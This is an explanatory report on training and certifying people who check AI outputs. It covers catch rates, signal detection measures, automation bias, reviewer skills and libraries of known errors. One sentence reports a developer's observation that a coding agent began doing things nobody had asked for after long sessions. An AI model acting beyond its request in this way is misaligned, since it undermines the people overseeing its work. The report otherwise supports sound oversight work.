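# Training and certifying people who check AI outputs

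## What output reviewers do and how their misses are counted

An output reviewer reads the outputs of an AI system and decides whether each one is acceptable before anyone acts on it. The output may be a draft radiology report, a change to a computer program or a ruling on a benefit claim. Organisations use reviewers because AI systems produce such documents quickly and mostly well, but not reliably enough for them to go out unread. The law also encourages review, since Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for people to oversee high-risk systems. However, the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. Whether a reviewer helps depends on how many flawed outputs they catch, which an organisation can learn only by counting.

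### The job in three workplaces

At Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in Chicago, an AI model drafts reports on X-ray images. According to Physics World, the draft reaches the radiologist's reporting software within seconds of the image, and the radiologist turns it into the final report. In a study of about 23,960 radiographs, reports took 159.8 seconds on average with a draft and 189.2 seconds without, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI boosts radiologist productivity by 15% at Northwestern Medicine*. In those 159.8 seconds, the radiologist has to study the image, compare the draft with it, correct the text and sign. The draft can contain a false statement or leave out a finding. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to notice something that is not on the page, though a radiologist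 can at least check the draft against the image.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they review code written by agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves). Typically the developer opens a "diff", a display of the lines that the agent changed, and goes through it file by file. One of the 17 checked and approved every line, since colleagues would later rely on that developer to know what the code did. Others saved effort by reading the test results instead of the code, reading the agent's plan instead of checking what it had done, or skimming the change and its summary. If the developer finds a fault and asks the agent to fix it, the review starts again, because the fix may have altered other parts of the code. Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers'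 own employer, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of checking exist than of how common each kind is.

The claims case comes from Nevada, where a state employee called a referee hears appeals over unemployment benefits. Under the old process, the referee held the hearing, read the file and wrote the decision. Under the new one, a Google-run tool reads the hearing record and the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports the agency's estimates that the draft will take five minutes and the human review 10 to 30 minutes. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director says it has fixed these faults. To find such errors, a referee has to check the draft against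 the statute and the file, because a ruling based on the wrong law can still read well.

Private insurers have similar posts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents in Australia that check a claim for spoiled food, look up the weather, test for fraud and work out a payment. A claims professional then reads a summary and makes the payment decision. That reviewer sees less of the raw material than the Nevada referee does. Some AI decisions get no reviewer. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that in German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims in 2025 went through fully automatically.

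These employers mostly publicise speed. Nevada DETR's own account, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reports a cut in turnaround time of up to 75%, and Allianz reports a cut of 80%. Northwestern's researchers did compare accuracy, and their peer review of 800 studies found no difference between AI-assisted and ordinary reports, according to ScienceBlog. That is reassuring about the finished reports, but it does not show what share of flawed drafts the radiologists corrected, since the same result could come from careful reviewers or from drafts with few errors.

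### Output reviewers and AI-system auditors

People use the title "AI auditor" for two jobs. An AI-system auditor assesses an AI system, or the organisation running it, against a standard or a law. An output reviewer judges one output at a time.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction within human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient. Systemic oversight covers many cases together. For example, a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and a hospital's compliance officer might order the retraining. Output reviewers do real-time oversight. Auditing is closest to compliance oversight, though an auditor may well come from outside the organisation.

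The two jobs can overlap, as they do in Nevada. The state's contract with Google required a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers had to judge nine in ten of the tool's decisions correct, and the agency tested the tool on old appeals. Testers read rulings just as referees do, but they are deciding whether the tool is good enough to use, while the referee who signs a ruling must decide whether it is right for that claimant. A tool can pass the test at 90% and still give the referee one wrong ruling in ten. Gaube and colleagues point out that these are roles, so the same employee may do both. But the roles require different skills, and most credentials sold to "AI auditors" are for people who assess systems.

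### Counting catches and misses

A reviewer either flags an output or passes it, and the output is either flawed or sound. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Output has a serious error | Catch | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct pass |

The *catch rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. The *error rate of the stream*, or prevalence, is the share of outputs reaching reviewers that contain a serious error.

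An invented team makes the arithmetic concrete, and later sections return to it. Twenty reviewers each read 200 outputs a week, which makes 4,000 for the team. Serious errors occur in 2% of them. The reviewers have a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In an average week:

- 80 flawed outputs arrive, of which the team catches 56 and misses 24;
- 3,920 sound outputs arrive, and the team wrongly flags 196 of them;
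- the team raises 252 flags in all, and 56 of those, or 22%, are right.

None of these rates was measured, but the workload and the error rate are plausible. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals check over 100 reports a day, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. The same paper puts the error rate in radiology reports at up to 15% to 20% and says 3% to 5% of those errors pose a real risk to the patient, or roughly 0.5% to 1% of reports. The 2% error rate falls between that range and the 10% that the Nevada contract would tolerate.

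The 22% surprises people, since a team that wrongly flags only one sound output in twenty seems careful. The cause is that sound outputs outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large pile. If *p* is the error rate of the stream, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pC* / (*pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Replacing the 2% with Nevada's 10%, while keeping the same reviewers, raises the share from 22% to 61%. The share is therefore a poor measure of reviewers, because it mostly reflects the stream of outputs they review.

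Percentage correct is a worse measure. The team's reviewers make the right call on 94.5% of outputs, but someone who passed every output without opening any of them would be right on 98%.

### Ability and threshold

A reviewer can raise their catch rate without getting any better at the job, since flagging every output gives a catch rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, measures separately how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs and how readily they flag outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for people who look for errors in AI outputs, including unfair outputs. For unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

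Suppose that every output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Flawed outputs arouse more of it on average, but the amounts overlap: a sound ruling may be oddly worded and a wrong one may read smoothly. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a certain level. How far apart the flawed and the sound outputs lie, on average, in the reviewer's mind is *d-prime* (written *d′*), the ability to tell good from bad. Where the reviewer sets the level is the *criterion* (*c*), the willingness to flag. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formulas, here with this report's terms in place of his:

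*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. A reviewer with a positive *c* is reluctant to flag outputs, and one with a negative *c* flags them readily.

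Take two members of the example team. Ana has the team's usual rates. Ben catches far more.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Errors caught per week (of 4) | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Ben | 87% | 15% | 2.16 | −0.05 | 3.5 | 29.4 |

Ana and Ben are equally able reviewers, but Ben flags outputs on less suspicion. A manager would be wrong to have Ben train Ana because of his higher catch rate, or to have Ana train Ben because she scores 94.5% correct and he scores 85%. Ana could match Ben's catch rate without training if her manager told her to flag anything that looked slightly off. If Ben had caught 87% of faulty outputs while wrongly flagging only 5% of sound ones, his *d′* would be 2.77, higher than Ana's, and it would make sense for him to train her.

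A test made up only of flawed outputs therefore cannot distinguish a skilled reviewer from one who flags too many outputs. Wixted calls this kind of one-sided testing a surprisingly common mistake in research. His formulas assume that suspicion is normally distributed, with equal spread for flawed and sound outputs. Real data often depart from that assumption, so a small difference in *d′* between two reviewers deserves little weight.

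Ben's threshold may still be the better one. If the whole team worked as he does, it would catch about 14 more errors a week and raise 392 more false alarms, or 29 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does and how much work a second look takes. It might be worthwhile for an X-ray, but probably not for an A$250 claim for spoiled food. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person deciding whether to accept an AI's advice and finds that a neutral threshold works best when the two are about equally accurate, while leaning towards acceptance works better when the AI is more accurate. But the model measures only accuracy, so it treats all mistakes as equally serious. In most review jobs some mistakes matter more than others, so the organisation should choose the threshold and tell its reviewers what it is. Training has to raise *d′*, which is harder than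 setting a threshold.

### Automation bias

Both measures assume that the reviewer examines the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with less checking than it needs. How much it needs depends on the stakes. A developer may only need to glance at a throwaway prototype, but a referee needs to do more than skim a ruling on someone's income.

Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs that developers trusted a model's output when they lacked the knowledge to check it. One developer, working with an unfamiliar software library, said they would usually "have to trust the model" on technical details. Another shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but reading code is not the same as checking it. Nevada state senator Skip Daly feared that this kind of trust could also grow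 gradually: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

Automation bias can look like a lack of skill in these figures. Suppose Ana starts approving half her outputs without reading them and examines the other half exactly as before. Her catch rate falls to 35% and her false-alarm rate to 2.5%. Her *d′* drops from 2.17 to 1.57, as if she had become worse at recognising errors, and her *c* doubles to 1.17. More teaching about errors would not help her much. To find out whether a reviewer can't recognise errors or has stopped looking for them, a manager needs other evidence, such as how long the reviewer spends on each output or whether she opens the source documents.

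### Why the work itself teaches so little

One might expect reviewers to improve simply by doing the job. The base figures suggest otherwise. Each member of the team meets about four serious errors a week among 200 outputs, and catches 2.8 of them. The other 1.2 go out under the reviewer's name, and in most cases nobody ever comes back about them. (Rarity also wears down attention, a separate problem that a later section takes up.)

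How often reviewers hear about a miss depends on who is hurt and whether they can tell. Faulty code may crash, which alerts the developer. A claimant wrongly refused benefits may go to court months later. A customer whom the insurer overpaid for spoiled food has no reason to report it. At Northwestern, radiologists issued formal corrections to 0.14% of AI-assisted reports, about 17 in 12,000. A radiologist who judged their own work by such corrections would think it nearly perfect. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a different study, of chest X-rays, in which other readers rated reports that radiologists had written themselves, and 17.8% of the ratings recorded a missed finding. That rate is more than a hundred times higher, although the hospitals and methods differ and a rater's opinion is not proof of an error.

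The feedback Ana does get covers only the outputs she flagged. If a colleague checks every flag, she learns each week that about ten were needless and about three were right, but she doesn't learn about the roughly one error she missed. She would naturally conclude that she should flag less, which would raise her threshold for flagging without making her better at telling errors from correct outputs.

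She and her manager can't conclude much from a good week either. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% will, by luck, catch all four of the week's errors about one week in four. She needs 25 weeks to see 100 errors, and even then a score of 70% would fit a true rate anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Someone would also have to find the misses first. Each week the team passes 3,748 outputs, 24 of which contain serious errors, so someone rechecking them would read about 156 outputs for every miss they found, assuming they overlooked none.

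## Deciding what a reviewer must be able to do

A syllabus for reviewers of AI outputs should start from the errors they miss. Vocational courses usually start from a list of the tasks in a job, but such a list would be little help in training a Nevada referee. The referee's tasks are to read the draft ruling, check it against the file and the law, and approve or amend it. A referee can do all of these and still approve a ruling that cites the wrong statute.

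Errors that reviewers miss are hard to find among the approved outputs, so ordinary work yields few of them to study. Researchers therefore plant errors in outputs to see how reviewers respond. Because they know where each error is, they can find out whether the people who missed it lacked knowledge or never looked.

### What reviewers miss

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether 12 people with teaching experience could catch scoring errors by an AI that marks teaching videos. The AI scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gave a written reason for each score. The researchers replaced some scores with false ones at least two points away. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the tampering. Participants rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. That is a *d′* of about 1.1,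 roughly half of Ana's, even though the researchers counted only the 26 errors that a viewer could verify from the video. Participants caught 55% of the scores that were four points out, but only 29% of those that were two points out.

Scores for teaching are partly a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately before they saw the AI's scores. A single researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments. Some of the misses may therefore be defensible judgments.

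Reviewers did not do much better on questions with definite answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had employees of a large technology company check answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. In the last of their three studies, 12 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer and free use of a browser. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) using the agent's ordinary log, and the same number using a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the redesigned display, but only because they stopped rejecting right answers.

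Catch rates like these show a problem, but trainers need them broken down by type of error to decide what to teach. Beck, Eckman and colleagues did this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had written them, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar material. The workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules on what to count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

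Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure from BlackBerry's report. To see that it was correct, they had to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, based on the local grid or on their supply contracts. Each of these percentages comes from very few tables, and the workers were not professionals, so the exact figures won't carry over to radiologists or referees. The pattern is more likely to carry over, because comparing two numbers is easier than applying a definition.

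### Six skills

A trainer can build a syllabus from errors that reviewers missed by asking what the reviewer would have needed to catch each one and get it fixed. In the recent studies, the answers can be grouped into six skills.

The most obvious requirement is *subject knowledge*, without which a reviewer has nothing to compare the output with. But people who know their job well can still be poor at checking AI output. At the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, proctors review recordings of candidates for signs of cheating. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) reports that these proctors scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks, yet in an experiment they accepted half of the false cheating alerts attributed to an AI.

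Reviewers also need to know *how their particular system fails*. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed. Knowing that this agent guesses a missing price and carries on would have helped the others much more than a general warning that AI makes things up.

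Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had picked up this kind of knowledge on their own. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour of continuous work, the agent started doing things nobody had asked for. Such knowledge goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, so a course has to draw it from a collection of recent errors, which the next section describes.

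A *checking procedure* specifies what a reviewer must establish before approving anything. The best evidence for having one comes from the Duolingo experiment, which Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) report in *When Machines Mislead*. They attached false alerts to 170 exam sessions in which neither the AI nor the proctors had found any cheating, and mixed them into the proctors' normal work. Each alert indicated that the candidate had copied text instead of composing it. These alerts stood in for AI errors, and the proctors rejected 50% of them. The company then changed its guidelines. Proctors could no longer count odd typing patterns, which were the AI's own evidence, and had to see suspicious behaviour in the video to uphold an alert. In a second round, with 170 other sessions, they rejected 71% of the false alerts.

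The proctors also rejected more of the genuine alerts, 13% instead of 9%. If all the genuine alerts were correct, *d′* rose from about 1.3 to 1.7, so the new rule did more than make the proctors readier to reject alerts. But nobody verified those alerts, and the two rounds were five months apart, so something else may have changed. The rule may also have made the proctors fairer. Before it, they rejected 68% of the false alerts against Western candidates and 18% of those against Chinese candidates. Afterwards they rejected 87% and 71%, though each group contained 30 candidates or fewer.

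A good procedure tests the result rather than the steps that led to it. In studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked sensible. In the second study, participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. The third study found no such advantage.

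The procedure should also ask distinct questions separately. Ortmann Lee gives the example of an AI that detects headphones on a candidate who is wearing a hearing aid. If the form asks only whether to flag the session, the proctor rightly answers no, and the company then records a valid detection as an error.

No reviewer can check everything this thoroughly, so choosing where to look is a skill. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most of them began by regrading every answer themselves, and all four groups later agreed that this could not work. One participant said that the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits. The groups then proposed checking only some of the answers, such as those with zero or full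 marks, unusual ones, or those from students whom the AI had failed. Some preferred whatever was easiest or most fun to check. The researchers did not count the errors that anyone found, so it's unclear which plan works best, but choosing the easy answers is plainly a bad one.

The people checking the web agent often verified its arithmetic, or compared its text with the screenshots, and missed an error somewhere else. Reviewers who must approve every output also have to choose what to check within each one. A referee with ten minutes should check the statute and the facts that decide the claim, and ignore the spelling of the employer's name.

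Several of the graders wanted to use the AI's stated confidence to find the doubtful cases. This would be risky without some checks on the confident cases, because confident errors would get the least scrutiny. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident.

In the same experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this among professional radiologists too, and access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A course that taught only distrust could therefore make some reviewers worse. Reviewers need *calibrated doubt*, which means that their confidence in an output matches its actual chance of being right.

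Attitudes to AI do predict misses. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their workers a week before the task. Those who were favourable to AI missed more errors, and the sceptics were more accurate overall. But the sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, and being quick to reject helps in a task like that. It helps much less in the example team's stream, where 98% of outputs are sound, so the result is a weak reason for that team to hire sceptics.

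A clearer display does not guarantee that reviewers' confidence will match their accuracy. In the web-agent study, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the redesigned display and 3.6 with the ordinary log.

The sixth skill is *acting on doubt*. One person in the first web-agent study saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated this kind of failure with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, beside a list that labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair mark was obviously 8 in one version and 2 in the other, so the teachers only had to change the mark, without needing to know or look up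 anything else.

When the student deserved 8, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the suggested 5 supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away if it supposedly came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the student deserved 2, the label made no reliable difference. For training, the 1.4-point gap matters more than the effect of the AI label, because the teachers left a large part of a three-point error in place whoever had supposedly made it. The AI label had a clear effect only among teachers who were confident with technology, though the comparison between the groups is uncertain. Either way, being comfortable with AI is no reason to excuse someone from this part of the course.

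Dong and colleagues found that experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, only slightly more often than when the AI was right (17%). This looks like the same reluctance, but the experts had rated every video before they saw the AI's scores, so an expert who rejected a false score and kept her own rating had done nothing wrong. By contrast, if an output reviewer doubts a draft and leaves it alone, the draft goes out.

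Part of the reluctance to mark something wrong comes from the task rather than the person. One grader in the workshops felt bad about taking marks away from students. The emissions workers flagged fewer figures when they also had to supply the right one. They also gave fewer false alarms, so the extra work seems to have raised their threshold for flagging without making their judgment worse. Beck and colleagues suggest having other people make the corrections, and one workshop group had a similar idea. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers changed nothing.

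A trainer can observe each of the six skills, provided that she looks for the right behaviour.

| Skill | Behaviour that shows it | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Reaches the right decision on a case before seeing the AI's version | Years in the post |
| Knowledge of how this system fails | Predicts from the request alone where the output is likely to go wrong | Knowing that AI "hallucinates" |
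| Checking procedure | Points to the passage in the source that supports each statement checked | Time spent on the output |
| Choosing where to look | Starts with the statements that would change the decision if they were false | Number of statements checked |
| Calibrated doubt | Is right about 80% of the time when 80% sure | General distrust of AI |
| Acting on doubt | Ends every doubt with a correction, a referral or a written reason for approval | A worried comment on an approved output |

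A very short review time shows that someone skipped an output, but time otherwise reveals little, which is why it is in the right-hand column. The emissions workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong.

An investigator can also use the table to work out why a reviewer missed an error. Suppose a referee has approved a ruling that cites the wrong statute. If she cannot name the right one from the facts alone, she needs to learn the law. If she can, the investigator can check the computer's log to see whether she opened the statute. If she opened it, saw the mismatch and approved the ruling anyway, more lessons in law would not help.

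### Errors that training cannot reach

Reviewers would miss some errors even after any reasonable amount of training, so those errors do not belong on a syllabus. It helps to sort errors by what a reviewer would need in order to catch them.

Some errors are *visible in the text*. If a draft ruling says on one page that the claimant resigned and on the next that she was made redundant, a careful reader can spot the contradiction from the draft alone. Other errors are *findable by checking a source*, as when a referee opens the statute a ruling relies on and sees that it is the wrong one. Others are *beyond the reviewer's knowledge*. A ruling may depend on whether a back injury prevented someone from doing warehouse work, and a referee with no medical training may be unable to judge that even with the whole file.

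A visible error can still go uncorrected, as the Greek teachers showed, and the remedy is practice in acting on what one sees. For errors that a source would reveal, reviewers need a procedure and the habit of following it. The 77% catch rate for figures from the wrong year or category probably overstates how well reviewers would do elsewhere, because the source was on the same screen. A reviewer who has to open and search another document has more chances to give up. The figures that broke the counting rules also belong in this class, despite the 31% catch rate, because the workers had the rules in front of them and a course could have taught them how to apply those rules. But workers could not have settled the BlackBerry figure from the table and the printed rules, however carefully they read them.

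Another error of this sort appeared in the teaching-video study, in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

If a reviewer's *d′* on a subject is 0, she cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and further training in reviewing does not help. Urging her to take more care only moves her threshold for rejecting an output, so to catch half the errors she would have to reject half of all outputs.

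A reviewer can learn a subject she doesn't know. What a referee cannot judge may be obvious to a doctor, and a developer who ships code in a language learned within the past month may know it well in a year. A course is worth the money when the same gap keeps causing reviewers to miss errors, but not when the question comes up only twice a year. An AI system can also produce outputs on far more subjects than one person can learn.

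The simplest alternative is to call in a specialist. But a reviewer with a *d′* of 0 can't tell when one is needed, so the organisation has to refer cases by topic. For example, any ruling that depends on a medical question goes to someone with medical training, however convincing the ruling looks.

AI tools can also help reviewers find errors. The AI in the video study flagged the meiosis error that all 12 experts had accepted. Dong and colleagues count up to 16 cases in which it may have caught something the experts missed, though some of these could be differences of opinion. But its scores were off by at least two points on 8% of items, so someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether its flags are right. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two different agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only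 if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

For mathematics and some software, a machine-checked proof can replace most of the reading. A program called a proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, so the reviewer does not have to follow the argument. She still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people wanted to prove, but that usually takes much less time. Another of the developers hoped ordinary software tests could do something similar, and argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the situations that someone thought of. With either method, the reviewer's main task is to check the description of what the code should do rather than the code itself.

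A trainer can sort missed errors by giving the flawed outputs, mixed with sound ones, to a good reviewer who has no time limit and isn't told which are flawed. She reads each output first without the sources, then with them. Any errors she still misses require, for practical purposes, knowledge the reviewers don't have.

Suppose the example team did this and the 80 serious errors in an average week divided as follows. The split, like the team, is invented.

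| Type of error | Arrive | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Findable by checking a source | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Beyond the reviewers' knowledge | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 56 | 24 |

If training eliminated every miss in the top two rows, reviewers would catch ten more errors a week, and the catch rate would rise from 70% to 82.5%. Halving those misses, which is still ambitious, would raise it to about 76%. Training alone could not meet a 90% target.

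Suppose that the 16 errors beyond the reviewers' knowledge all lie among 400 outputs that raise medical questions. The reviewers cannot pick out the 16, so all 400 go to a specialist. If she catches 12, the team gains ten catches a week, as many as perfect training would have added. Each extra catch takes 40 specialist readings. Together with the halved misses, this would bring the catch rate to about 89%. The specialist has less work if the referee sends her only the medical question and the relevant evidence, not the whole ruling.

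## Building a library of known errors

Reviewers need examples of an AI system's failures to learn from, and trainers need further examples to test them with. An *error library* is a maintained collection of *known-answer cases*, which are outputs whose errors, or absence of errors, experts have established beforehand. An organisation builds one in this order:

1. Collect outputs that contain serious errors.
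2. Classify each error by type.
3. Establish the right answer and record the evidence for it.
4. Rate how hard the error is to find.
5. Pair the flawed outputs with sound ones.
6. Release each case for practice or for testing, but not for both.
7. Retire cases that are out of date, too easy or too well known.

### Collecting the errors

The easiest errors to collect are those that reviewers have caught in live work, because someone has usually written down what was wrong. But this collection leaves out the errors that everyone missed. In the example team, errors visible in the text make up 64% of the errors the reviewers caught but only 17% of those they missed. Reviewers who practised on the team's catches would spend most of their time on the kinds of errors they already find.

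Some misses come to light later through appeals, complaints or crashes, and these are the most valuable cases. Rechecking approved outputs finds others, but takes about 156 readings per miss. Running the AI system on old cases whose answers are settled, and keeping its mistakes, often takes less work. Nevada tested its tool on old appeals and could have built a library this way. This method collects errors that a reviewer would have noticed as well as those a reviewer would have missed.

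Experts can also plant errors in sound outputs. OpenAI did this to train and score CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors edited the code to add subtle bugs and explained each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. On average, the planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than a second set that people had caught in ordinary work, but they were less like the mistakes the model made by itself.

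OpenAI has since moved from CriticGPT to a successor that can read a whole code repository and run the code. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and did not suit practical use. One test of the successor had the same bias as live catches, because it used only problems that people had already confirmed. The test could not show whether the successor was right when it reported something new.

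The third source is a model that plants errors on request. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 this way for several of the datasets of flawed reasoning in *FindTheFlaws*. In one, they started from 187 problems with expert solutions and kept 95 after reviewing the model's corrupted versions by hand. In another, experts revised 165 of the model's 198 flawed drafts. A model saves writing time, but an expert still has to read every case.

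| Source | Realism | Cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in live work | High | Low per case, but rare types take months to collect | Leaves out errors that everyone missed |
| Planted by experts | Depends on how well the expert knows the AI's habits | High, because one expert writes and another checks | Favours errors that experts can imagine |
| Generated by models | Fluent, but the mix of errors may be unnatural | Low to write, high to check | Favours errors that the model finds easy to produce |

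For most organisations, the best order is to collect known misses first, then collect the AI's mistakes on old cases, and then plant errors of the types that are still scarce.

### What a record contains

*FindTheFlaws*, a collection of five datasets, is a useful model for a library because it records whether there is an error and where it is.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the errors | Who settled the answer |
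|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own answers, chosen so that 80% were wrong | The exam's answer key and two clinicians |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 198 difficult science questions | GPT-4's drafts, mostly revised by experts | The question's author and an expert validator |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4's corruptions of expert solutions | The researchers, working from the expert solutions |
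| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Bugs planted by GPT-4 that it then failed to notice | Test runs, two programmers and a lecturer for disputes |
| CELS | 113 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arguing for both answers | Two or three experts, sentence by sentence |

A typical record holds a question, its right answer, and one or more worked solutions labelled correct or flawed. For a flawed solution, it usually gives the step where the first error occurs or an expert's description of the error. Without that detail, a trainer cannot tell whether someone who rejected the output had found the real problem. In tests by Recchia and colleagues, the AI model GPT-4o rejected 48% of the wrong medical answers but identified the error experts had described in only 30%.

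The programmers also had to support their verdicts. Anyone who judged a program wrong supplied an input on which it failed, and anyone who judged it right supplied four inputs that it handled correctly. In a benefits office, the equivalent is citing the relevant page of the file or the law.

Suppose the example team reviews draft rulings on unemployment benefits and sorts errors into eight types: wrong law, wrong name or number, invented fact, fact left out, internal contradiction, misapplied rule, evidence from the wrong person or period, and a conclusion that does not follow. A full record might look like this, with invented contents.

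| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 0147, version 2 |
| AI system | Drafting tool, September 2026 model |
| Origin | Live error, discovered on appeal; names and dates changed |
| Output | Two-page draft refusing benefits because the claimant resigned without good cause |
| Sources supplied | Hearing transcript, employer's letter, rules in force on the hearing date |
| Verdict | Flawed, serious |
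| Error type | Fact left out |
| Location | Page 2, third paragraph of the findings |
| What is wrong | No mention that the employer had cut her hours from 38 to 15 a week |
| Evidence | Transcript, page 6; rule 12, under which a cut of more than half is good cause |
| Right answer | Allow benefits |
| How a reviewer can find it | By checking a source |
| What counts as a catch | Flagging the missing hours or the finding on good cause, and nothing else |
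| Experts | Two, working separately; both found the error |
| Difficulty | Medium; 6 of 10 trial readers caught it |
| Sound partner | Case 0148 |
| Use | Practice only, from 2 November 2026 |
| Next review | 2 May 2027, or when rule 12 or the model changes |

The origin field is easy to neglect. *SecureCode audit fixes* describes software security training datasets whose records contained invented details about incidents. The maintainers traced 14 of the records to real incidents and relabelled the rest as representative scenarios. The lessons about code were unaffected, but the original records would have misled anyone using them to work out which errors are common.

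### When experts disagree about the answer

Breast screening programs can confirm the right answer for many of their test cases by biopsy or by waiting to see whether cancer appears, as a later section describes. For most AI outputs, the right answer is whatever competent people agree on after reading the sources, and they often disagree.

In the surgical part of CELS, two clinicians gave the same verdict on 80% of sentences. Recchia and colleagues asked three more clinicians to judge 168 of the sentences the two had agreed on, and the majority of the three supported the original verdict on 91%, so about one agreed answer in eleven was still open to challenge. Two experts are probably enough for a practice case, because a reviewer who objects can get the answer corrected, but a test that affects someone's job should have three experts from the start.

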